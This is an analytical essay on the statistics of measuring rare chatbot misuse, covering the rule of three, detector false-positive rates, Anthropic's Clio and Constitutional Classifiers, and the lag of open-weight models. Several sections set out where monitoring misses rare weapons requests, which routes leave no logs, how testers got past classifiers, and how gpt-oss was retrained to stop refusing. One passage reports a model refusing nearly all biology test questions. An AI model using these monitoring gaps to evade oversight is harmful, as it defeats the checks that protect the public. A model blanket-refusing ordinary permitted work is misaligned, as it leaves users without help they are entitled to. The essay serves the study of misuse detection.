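Assuming the highest rate compatible with zero observed cases is also not always cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and none had yet been seen. If they used the rule of three's upper limit for the false-alarm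 rate, 3/13,000, her chance of having the disorder was about 2%. If they assumed that false alarms never happened, it was 100%. With a prior based on expert advice, it was about 5%. The "conservative" false-alarm rate therefore gave the most reassuring estimate. Similarly, if a company's detector gives no false alarms in a test, and the company assumes the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that result, it will dismiss more of the detector's alerts as mistakes.

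Pessimism also builds up when someone combines several worst cases, as Quigley and colleagues point out. If someone used the lowest plausible value for each of the five shares in the first section's formula, the resulting number of attackers would be far more extreme than any of the five values alone, and a 95% label on it would no longer be meaningful.

### One jailbreak in 13,455 conversations

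A study by the company Knostic is a good test of these methods because its main result is based on a single case. *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Aharon, 2025) covers 13,455 conversations that people had made public through sites such as ShareGPT. Software classified each conversation by topic and by seven kinds of risk, including violence and illegal activity. It also used more than 15 text patterns based on known tactics to search for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to break its own rules. Aharon's team checked a sample of the classifications by hand.

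The software found one jailbreak, in which the user asked about an explosive as part of a role-play and got a partial answer. Aharon called the rate of 0.007% negligible. Knostic titled its announcement of the study *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*, referring to the 99.06% of conversations that contained nothing sensitive or against the rules.

The percentage is right, since one in 13,455 is 0.0074%. But the exact 95% limits for a single case are 0.0253 and 5.57, and dividing them by 13,455 gives an interval from about 2 in a million to about 4 in 10,000. On a platform with a hundred million conversations, that is between about 200 and 41,000 jailbreaks.

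The study has even less bearing on weapons that could kill many people. None of its seven risk categories was specific to weapons. It classed 49 conversations as related to violence, and most of those were historical or scientific discussions. Even if none of the 13,455 conversations had been a request for help with a mass-casualty weapon, the true rate could be as high as 2 in 10,000 by the rule of three. Five hundred people would be about one in 1.4 million ChatGPT users. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain such a request about 1% of the time, so we would expect to find none whether or not hundreds of people were asking.

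The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, and these conversations were not a random sample, because people chose to publish them. WildChat gives an idea of how much this can matter. One widely shared prompt for getting around refusals came from 531 of its users. If each of them had used it in only one conversation, that would be about 5 in 10,000 of WildChat's conversations, which is above the top of Knostic's interval, and that is one prompt among many. The comparison is rough, because the two teams searched in different ways and WildChat's users are hard to count. But neither group is typical of chatbot users, since WildChat probably attracted people who wanted to try things anonymously, while people posting to a sharing site choose conversations they are happy for others to read.

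Aharon attributes the clean results partly to impression management, people's habit of presenting themselves well in public, and suggests that the problematic conversations are in private accounts. Aharon also warns that a lack of evidence "does not necessarily indicate the absence of the phenomenon". Knostic's announcement includes this caution, but below a headline that readers could easily take as a finding about AI use in general. The headline is accurate for publicly shared chats, but would-be attackers have little reason to share theirs.

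### When the formula does not apply

The rule of three applies to n independent trials, each with the same chance of turning up a case. Messages are not independent, because a person who sends one message about weapons is likely to send others. Suppose an analyst reads a million messages, 20 from each of 50,000 users, and finds no weapons requests. Treating every message as a trial gives an upper limit of 3 in a million messages. But if people who want a weapon mention it in most of their messages, each user's other 19 messages add almost no information to the first. The sample then counts as about 50,000 trials, and the upper limit is 60 in a million users, or 42,000 people on ChatGPT.

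Reading one message from each of a million users can miss most of those planning an attack. If someone planning an attack mentions it in one message out of a hundred, a single random message has a 1% chance of revealing it. The million messages then give about as much evidence as 10,000 full user histories, and the upper limit on the share of such users rises to 300 in a million. An estimate of how many users are planning attacks should treat each user's whole record as one trial. Samples of separate messages suit other purposes, such as measuring how much of a chatbot's traffic is homework.

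Truly random samples are also rare. The ChatGPT study, for example, left out people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. A larger sample would narrow the interval only for the remaining users. If people planning an attack tend to opt out, even a hundred times as many conversations would reveal very little about them.

Companies can avoid sampling by running detection software over all their traffic. If the question is only how many of this year's users made weapons requests, a full scan removes the sampling error, and the rule of three no longer applies. But software that misses half the weapons requests in a sample will also miss about half in a full scan.

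Chance also affects any prediction for next year, even if the company scans every log and confirms every case. If it finds three cases this year, the same process might have produced one or six. The exact 95% limits on the underlying rate are 0.6 to 8.8 cases a year, and they apply to next year only if nothing else changes.

### Years without an attack

The same calculation works for time. If attacks happen at a steady average rate of λ per year, the probability of none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of λ ≈ 3/T. If there has been no AI-assisted mass-casualty biological attack in about four years of public chatbots, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 attacks a year. The formula of Quigley and colleagues gives a best estimate of about 0.1 a year. Few people would believe the upper figure, because such attacks were very rare before chatbots existed, but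 four years without an attack are not enough to exclude it by themselves.

Counting person-years of chatbot use instead of calendar years does not lower the limit on the total number of attacks society could expect each year. Suppose chatbots averaged 400 million users over the four years, for 1.6 billion person-years in total. With no attacks, the limit is about 1.9 per billion person-years, which looks far stronger. But if 400 million people use chatbots next year, the limit for that year is 1.9 per billion multiplied by 400 million, which is 0.75 again. More users lower the limit per person, but they raise the number of people it applies to by the same proportion.

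Assuming a steady rate is also generous, because the chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026 and the early years may be poor evidence about the present. Counting only the period since summer 2025, when OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk, leaves slightly more than a year of data and raises the limit to between two and three attacks a year. Each substantial improvement in models makes some of the earlier record less relevant.

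Engineers worked through a very similar problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. Civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They asked how anyone could show that a program was that reliable, and started with the most favorable result, a test with no failures.

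Suppose the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of it running for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after any failure-free period there is an even chance of a failure before the same length of time has passed again. An observer would need to have watched a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion.

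For four years without an attack, the formula gives a 50% chance of an attack within the next four years and a 20% chance within the next year. These are not sensible forecasts, because we know other things about biological attacks, but they show how little we can conclude from the four years alone. Someone who puts the chance for next year closer to 0.1% may be right, but nearly all of that confidence has to come from other knowledge.

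Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to about 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

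Testing for very rare failures is practical when engineers can generate a system's inputs much faster than real life does. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can get through the expected test time in 16 days. Nobody can speed up human behaviour in the same way to see how often attacks happen. Researchers can quickly test whether a model gives dangerous answers, but they have to wait to find out who will use them. By the rule of three, showing that AI-assisted attacks happen less than once a century would take 300 years without one.

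Littlewood and Strigini warn that a long failure-free test run is weak evidence about real use if the test inputs do not resemble real ones. Engineers had no reliable way to convert results from one environment to another. An analyst who uses voluntarily shared conversations to draw conclusions about private ones has the same difficulty.

They also considered whether several weak sources of reassurance, such as a clean test and a developer's good record on earlier products, could add up to a strong one. They found that the combination helped, but not dramatically. Otherwise, high confidence after the test requires high confidence before it, and that prior confidence needs its own scientific basis. In one of their examples, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach those odds, the engineers essentially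 have to believe in them before the test begins.

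## What a detector can pick out when true cases are very rare

A company that scans every conversation avoids sampling error, but its software still misses some weapons requests and flags many harmless conversations. When true requests are rare enough, false alarms outnumber them by thousands to one, so the number of flags is almost useless for estimating the number of true requests. People can still find some true requests by reading the flagged conversations, but this takes time, intrudes on privacy, and finds only the kinds of request the software looks for.

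### From a conversation to a closed account

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers, before or after delivery. Investigators also use Clio, which groups similar conversations, and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. The company calls its investigations a safety net for harms that its standard large-scale detection missed. It closes an account if investigators conclude that the user has broken the rules. A rare case can be missed at any of these stages.

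A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the company acts only on scores above a threshold. A request that scores just below the threshold is treated like a harmless conversation from then on, although investigators may still find it another way, such as through an outside tip.

Clio groups conversations by converting its summaries of them into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest of a preset number of group centres, so even a conversation that resembles nothing else in the data ends up in a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that rare topics can be put in groups that fit them poorly. They also keep the number of groups secret, because someone could use it to work out how much coordinated activity could occur without forming its own group.

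The next step, in which a model names and describes each group, can hide a rare case completely. The model reads 50 summaries drawn at random from the group, plus 50 from just outside it for contrast. It is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two. If a group of 1,000 conversations about chemistry homework contains a single weapons request, there is a 5% chance that the model reads its summary. Even then, a model following its instructions would choose a name that fits the homework.

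Analysts can also sort groups of conversations by how concerning they are, on a scale from 1 to 5. But if 999 conversations in a group score 1 and one scores 5, the group's average is only 1.004. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The summaries of individual conversations are less of a problem, since 96% of the 200 that the team checked by hand were accurate. The mistakes came mostly from long conversations on several topics.

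Human reviewers see only what the earlier stages pass on, and they have limited time. Banned users can also return. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic recognised the operator, but a returning user whom nobody recognises starts without the history that made them stand out.

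### One hundred true requests in a billion conversations

Suppose that a service carries 1 billion conversations in a year and that 100 of them are true weapons requests. (These numbers are invented.) The prevalence, the share of conversations that truly belong to the category, is one in 10 million. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the true requests. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, which means that it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Then:

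- True flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False flags: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000
- Positive predictive value (the share of flags that are true): 90 / 1,000,090 ≈ 0.009%

A reviewer would have to read about 11,000 flagged conversations to find one true request, even though the company could truthfully describe this detector as 99.9% accurate. If the detector caught every true request, it would add only ten conversations to the million already flagged.

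Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in software that searches a network's records for break-ins. In his example, the network produced a million records a day, and about 20 of them came from an attack. Even if the software caught all 20, its false-alarm rate would have to be around one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Weapons requests in the invented example are 200 times rarer than his attack records, so the false-alarm rate would have to be around one in 20 million for two-thirds of the alarms to be real.

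A company can reduce the number of flagged conversations by raising the detector's threshold, but it will then miss more of the true requests. The rates in this table are also invented, though the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True requests flagged, out of 100 | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are true | Reading time at two minutes each |
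|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 10 million | 0.001% | 333,000 hours |
| Low (as above) | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1 million | 0.009% | 33,000 hours |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100,000 | 0.06% | 3,300 hours |
| Very high | 30% | 0.001% | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 330 hours |

The best threshold depends on how much the company can read. With 3,300 hours of reviewers' time, it could read everything flagged at the high threshold and see 60 true requests. At the low threshold, it could read only a tenth of what was flagged and would see about nine. The high threshold is better here, even though the detector misses four times as many true requests at that setting.

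### What the number of flags can reveal

If a company knows its detector's error rates, it might seem able to skip the reading and correct the count mathematically. Epidemiologists do this routinely with a formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978), *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. Let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and q the share of people who test positive. The positives consist of true cases that the test catches and healthy people whom it wrongly flags, so

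q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The formula works well for common conditions. If 13.5% of people test positive, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%, the estimated prevalence is 8.5/85, or 10%. A small error in the false-positive rate barely changes this estimate. Using 5.05% instead of 5% gives 9.9%.

The same small mistake ruins the estimate for weapons requests. In the invented example, the detector flags 1,000,090 conversations out of a billion. The estimated number of true requests depends on the false-positive rate that the company plugs in:

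| False-positive rate assumed | Estimated true requests |
|---|---|
| 0.099% | 11,200 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 100 |
| 0.101% | −11,000 |

The formula estimates the number of true cases by subtracting the estimated number of false flags from the total number of flags. When nearly every flag is false, the difference is small and mostly error. An error of one part in a hundred in the number of false flags moves the estimate of true cases from 100 to more than 11,000, or to an impossible negative number.

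No company could measure its false-positive rate accurately enough to avoid this. Suppose a company ran its detector on a million conversations that people had confirmed were harmless, and the detector flagged 1,000 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.094% to 0.106%, which is twelve times as wide as the gap between the correct rate and either of the wrong ones in the table. To reduce the standard error to 100 conversations in a billion, the company would need to test about 100 billion confirmed harmless conversations, a hundred times the year's traffic. The rate also changes with what people talk about. A disease outbreak in the news would probably lead to more innocent questions about viruses, and so to more false flags.

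Chance would hide the true requests even if the company knew the rate exactly. Currie (1968), in *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, worked out by how much for chemists measuring faint radioactivity. Their instruments register some counts when there is no sample at all, and this background varies randomly. If the expected background is B, the number of counts typically varies by about √B. Currie set two conditions:

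1. With no true signal, the total should be high enough to count as a detection only 5% of the time. This puts the decision level at 1.645 × √B above the expected background.
2. The true signal should be large enough to exceed that level 95% of the time. The smallest signal that does so is the detection limit:

detection limit ≈ 2.71 + 3.29 × √B

With a background of 1 million false flags, √B is 1,000 and the detection limit is about 3,300 true flags. Because the detector catches only 90% of true requests, there would have to be about 3,700 of them, rather than the 100 in the example, before the company could rely on the count to show that any existed. If the company had to estimate the background from an equal amount of traffic known to be clean, the multiplier in Currie's formula would be 4.65 and the limit would be about 4,700 true flags.

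Raising the threshold makes it possible to detect a smaller number of true requests from the count. At the highest threshold in the earlier table, the background is 10,000 and the limit falls to about 330 true flags, or 1,100 true requests. The detector misses most true requests at this threshold, but the background shrinks much faster than the number of true flags, so the remaining ones are easier to notice. If there were only 100 true requests, they would still be too few to detect.

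Thirty new attackers, or 300, could join a service without visibly changing the total number of flags. A company that reports no change in that total has therefore shown very little about whether it has more attackers than before.

### Reading the flagged conversations

Having reviewers read the flagged conversations lowers the detection limit, because the background then includes only the harmless conversations they wrongly confirm as weapons requests. If they make that mistake once in 100,000 harmless flags, a million flags leave a background of 10, and Currie's formula gives a limit of about 13 true flags. If they never make it, the limit is about three, which is essentially the rule of three.

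Having people review every flagged conversation would greatly reduce the uncertainty, but at two minutes each, a million conversations would take 33,000 hours, or about 18 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that many reviewers, but two minutes is enough only for obvious cases. Anthropic investigated the blocked chikungunya request partly because the application described civilian researchers while the work was to take place at a military institute. Someone had to notice that discrepancy and look into it.

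Human review also lets staff see the private conversations of a million people who did nothing wrong, including doctors, novelists and frightened parents. Reviewers could also easily miss a true case after reading 10,000 harmless conversations in a row.

Companies reduce the amount people have to read by having a second program check what the first detector flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector called a probe, which needs little computing power, screens every exchange using Claude's internal calculations as Claude writes. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing power, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to refuse. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges passed on ends in a refusal.

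In the invented example, an extra AI reader might keep 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That would leave about 86 true conversations among 10,000 false ones, which people could read in about 340 hours, but it would lose four or five more true cases. AI reading is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a million would cost about $490.

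A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag a question about vaccine research, the false alarm remains. Cunningham and colleagues compared their detectors' scores on attempted jailbreaks and found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Together, the probe and classifier also blocked more attacks than either did alone.

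Another way to reduce the share of false flags is to search where true cases are more common. Suppose investigators have some outside reason to suspect 100,000 conversations, and these include 20 of the 100 true requests. The original detector would correctly flag 18 of those requests and wrongly flag about 100 other conversations, so 15% of the flags would be correct instead of 0.009%. Anthropic took this approach in its 30-day sweep of activity tied to adversarial state institutions, starting with who the users were. The improvement applies only inside the chosen group, and the other 80 true requests are still in the remaining traffic.

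A company can also give priority to accounts that set off the detector repeatedly, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests. Suppose the billion conversations come from 10 million users with 100 each. If false alarms were random, only about 1,500 harmless users would have three or more, which is far fewer cases to review than a million conversations. But false alarms are not random, and a virologist may set off the detector every working day. Looking for three or more alarms would also miss someone who asks one serious question and leaves.

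### Published false-positive rates

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented detectors of this kind. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations, which a model writes from a list of what is allowed and forbidden. The version it presented in early 2025 increased refusals by 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If the true rate were 0.38%, a billion conversations would produce 3.8 million false flags.

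Cunningham and colleagues tested their newer version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 500,000 flags, and Currie's detection limit would be about 2,300 true flags. At the older rate of 0.38%, the limit would be about 6,400. The false-positive rate fell by 87% but the limit fell by only 64%, because the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of background flags.

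Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but it is the share of all queries that the system refused, and probably nobody confirmed that each one was harmless. If true requests are as rare as they seem, the two rates are nearly the same, so 0.05% is a fair ceiling on the false-positive rate. The positive predictive value can't be calculated from it without knowing how many of the flagged queries were true requests.

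The published rate is also per query, while the billion in the example is a count of conversations. If harmless conversations contain ten queries each, and each query has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, about 0.5% of those conversations would get at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because false flags are likely to cluster in the same conversations, but it could still be several times the published rate.

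Refusing few queries is only one of the aims in building a detector. Two intermediate versions by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.038% and 0.036% of queries on real traffic. The version the company finally chose refused slightly more, but it cost much less to run and testers' attacks succeeded against it less often. A different balance between these aims would have produced a different number of flags from the same users.

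An average false-flag rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among scientists. If biology research queries made up 1% of traffic and received all the false flags, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This matters for detecting weapons requests because a trained attacker's questions would be mixed in with those of legitimate biologists, where false alarms are most common and review is hardest.

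Claude Fable 5 shows how far a company can move the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the model's release while it worked on a more precise one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests AI models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The model also refused about 35% of the tasks in another test, which consists of long tasks with checkable results.

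Those rates come from test questions and do not show how many ordinary users were refused. But a count of biology flags from a classifier that broad would mostly measure how many people ask about biology. A fall in the count after Anthropic narrowed the classifier would not be evidence about attackers. Anthropic's support pages list biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but give no figures.

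### Requests the tools leave out by design

Some true requests go missing because a tool is working as its makers intended. For example, under its privacy rules for general research, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations. A model then reads the descriptions of the remaining groups and removes any that contain private information. Anthropic's description of these safeguards doesn't give the exact minimums, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how well Clio protects privacy, uses a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove.

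These rules protect people who could otherwise be identified from an unusual topic. They also mean that Clio's published results on ordinary use are not evidence that weapons requests are absent. If 20 people had asked for help with a nerve agent, the rules could have deleted their group before any analyst saw it. Anthropic's safety investigators run Clio without either rule, so the omission affects research reports and not enforcement. But the investigators would still find the 20 requests only if they formed a recognisable group or showed up in some other way.

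The biology classifier has a larger gap because it focuses on novices and known weapons. It does not cover researchers who design new compounds, so it let most of the venom and toxin work through. Anthropic argues that a classifier cannot reliably identify a person's intent in highly technical work, so it cannot allow the beneficial uses while preventing the harmful ones.

The sensitivity of a detector like this varies with the kind of user. Suppose that 100 people are seeking help with a weapon, of whom 50 are novices asking about known agents and 50 are experts working on new ones. The detector catches 95% of the novices and 5% of the experts, or 50 people in all. If the company tests the detector only on novice questions, it will estimate the sensitivity at 95% and conclude that about 53 people were seeking help. It would miss nearly half of the actual total, including almost everyone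 with the skills to succeed.

The scope of detection also changes over time. Anthropic recently launched classifiers to detect and block requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development more effectively. If it flags more explosives requests over the next year, the new classifiers will be one obvious reason.

### Testing a detector with planted conversations

A company can measure sensitivity by planting test weapons requests and counting how many its system catches. Airports test their security staff similarly, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. For chatbots, specialists would write the test conversations, send them through ordinary accounts among real traffic, and remove them from the statistics afterwards. If the reviewers do not know which conversations are tests, the exercise measures their performance as well as the classifier's.

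Suppose a company plants 100 such conversations. Its classifier flags 90, and its reviewers confirm 63 of those. The classifier's sensitivity is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%, and the whole process catches about 63%. If the company also confirmed three real cases that year, its best estimate of the true number is 3/0.63, or about five. Allowing for chance in the count of three gives a range of about one to 14. False flags do not overwhelm this estimate, as they do the Rogan-Gladen correction, because the reviewers have already removed them.

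No AI provider appears to have published a figure of this kind for weapons requests on its live service. The published results come from test sets. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude with Constitutional Classifiers refused over 95% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, compared with 14% without them. This result is useful for judging how well the system blocks known attacks, but it is a poor guide to how well it stops people who keep adjusting their approach. In a public demonstration the same month, 339 participants seriously tried to get past the classifiers, and within a week four had obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

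The later system did better. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. Expert testers working outside the reward programme had broken an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Results like these measure how hard it is to get a dangerous answer out of the model. For counting attackers, the more relevant number is the share of people making dangerous requests whom a detector notices, whether or not they get an answer. When Claude refuses a clumsy request by itself, that is good for safety, but the request isn't counted unless a detector records it.

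Tamkin and colleagues came closer to a planted test when they built artificial conversations on known subjects and checked whether Clio could recover them. Clio assigned 94% of ordinary conversations to the right category and 84% of concerning ones, which covered subjects such as drug manufacturing and the glorification of violence. But the 19,488 concerning conversations fell into only 18 categories, with more than 1,000 in each. The test shows that Clio can sort subjects that each make up about a twentieth of the data, but it didn't test whether Clio would find one conversation in a million.

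The team compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate AI rating on a sample of 500,000 real conversations. The two measures agreed fairly well from group to group, with a correlation of 0.71, but the mismatches showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method is good for finding mistakes that occur hundreds of times. But if weapons requests were as rare as in the invented example, a sample of this size would contain 0.05 of them on average, so there would almost certainly be none to examine.

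Planted tests include only the kinds of conversation their writers thought of. A request written by a specialist in biological weapons may be much easier to recognise than the fragmentary questions of a real attacker. If so, the 63% in the example is too high and the estimate of five cases is too low. The company could plant a wider variety of conversations, including some whose purpose is hard to see, and report a separate result for each type. It would probably find that its detector works very well on some types and barely at all on others.

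## Attackers who do not appear in the logs

Planted conversations measure how well a company handles the messages it receives, but they give no information about people whose messages go elsewhere. The first section's formula excludes those people through u, the share of attackers who consult a chatbot, and c, the share of those who use a logged channel.

### Routes that leave no record

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this privacy among the benefits of such models. A hospital, for example, can use one without sending patient records to anybody. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never monitor this private use, ban a user or withdraw the model. People without suitable hardware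 can pay a company that hosts open-weight models. The host may keep records, but they don't appear in the developer's statistics.

Some threat actors already use local models alongside logged ones. In one of the conventional weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for electronic warfare. The researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. If the researcher had used only the local model, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate.

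Businesses ask for zero data retention for ordinary reasons, such as a duty of confidentiality to clients. The provider can still run a classifier that blocks a request as it arrives, but it cannot later work out what a user was doing. Anthropic could not have reviewed the bird flu researcher's messages if it had kept none of them.

Resellers buy access to a model and sell it to their customers, often in places where the developer doesn't offer the service. The developer sees the reseller's accounts but not the individual customers. Other people use a provider that monitors less. That provider may have a complete record of a dangerous conversation, but nobody will find it without searching the logs.

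An attacker may not use a chatbot at all. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers decades before chatbots existed. Even attackers who use a chatbot may not need it. Members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked one how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and Pearl thinks a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much.

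People who use no AI fall outside the definition of catastrophic misuse, but they still matter to the argument from scarce requests, which relies on the claim that few people are trying to make such weapons. Chatbot logs cannot support that claim for people who work from textbooks, because the logs don't record them, and any of these people could start using a model next year.

### How far open-weight models lag

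An attacker who avoids logged services usually has to use a weaker model. Several organisations have measured the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. They express it as a lag, the time since the best closed models were about as good as today's best open-weight models.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability, while AISI compared models on cyber tasks only. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's overall level from a set of tests, using a method adapted from exam scoring. It tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives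 a newer figure for cyber.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

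It is unclear from these estimates whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it narrowed on cyber tasks, while Epoch's general average rose from three months to four. The estimates come from different tests and models, so some disagreement is expected, but all of them are well under a year.

The table has no figures for biology, and AISI warns against extending its cyber result to other abilities. The closest evidence comes from the non-profit SaferAI. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

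Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so a capability guarded on a logged service this year may be available without a log next year. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in summer 2025 and rated as high-risk, scores 150.0 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. It therefore took a little over eight months for a model with about GPT-5's general ability to become downloadable. The scores' margins of error overlap, and the index measures general ability rather than biology. But if the open model's ability in biology kept pace, a person whom ChatGPT refused in August 2025 could have had a comparable model at home by the following spring, and OpenAI's log would contain the refused question but none of the questions they asked that model.

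There is some reason to think a model's biology ability keeps pace with its general ability. OpenAI used only about half as much of certain biology data when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data made little difference.

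Some of the catching up may also come from distilling closed models, which means a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba covertly collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used them to help train its Qwen models. Anthropic also reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards don't transfer. These claims deserve some caution because Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its products. But the mechanism is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost every task. Pearl guessed that it might take about two years for unrestricted versions of the most alarming 2026 models to appear, but the measured lags suggest it could be sooner.

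### Worst-case tests of open-weight models

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good biology data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests, gave it further training in biology with a web browser, and tested the result.

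On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the average of human experts. The retrained version remained well below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one in-house test and lower on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

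o3 was below the level that OpenAI calls High, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below it too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level, so OpenAI judged that the release added little.

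This is probably the most careful published test of its kind, and it supports the decision to release that model, but it is weaker evidence about what attackers can do on unlogged channels. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models, and they acknowledge that this understates how dangerous those models could become. An attacker can start from whichever model responds best to retraining. The result has also quickly become outdated, since Kimi K2.6 scores above both gpt-oss (140.8) and o3 (147.3) on Epoch's index.

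Comparing each release with what is already available also fails to account for gains that add up across many companies' releases. Suppose each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the best existing one on a biology test. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds little, but after ten releases the best available model scores 20 points higher.

Meta's August 2026 assessment of its open-weight model Muse Glimmer relies on comparisons with other models. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, gives scores on six biology and chemistry tests. Muse Glimmer scored about the same as other models of its size and lower than the larger open-weight Kimi K3 on all six. Meta concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats and rated the risk moderate or lower. The card reports no test of a version retrained for harmful use.

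Meta is probably right about the difference its own model makes, but people can already privately run models that outscore expert virologists on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test. The experts average 22.1%, while Muse Glimmer, which runs on a good laptop, got 37.0% and Kimi K3 got 48.0%. Neither model can replace a virologist, because answering questions about laboratory problems is much easier than working in a laboratory.

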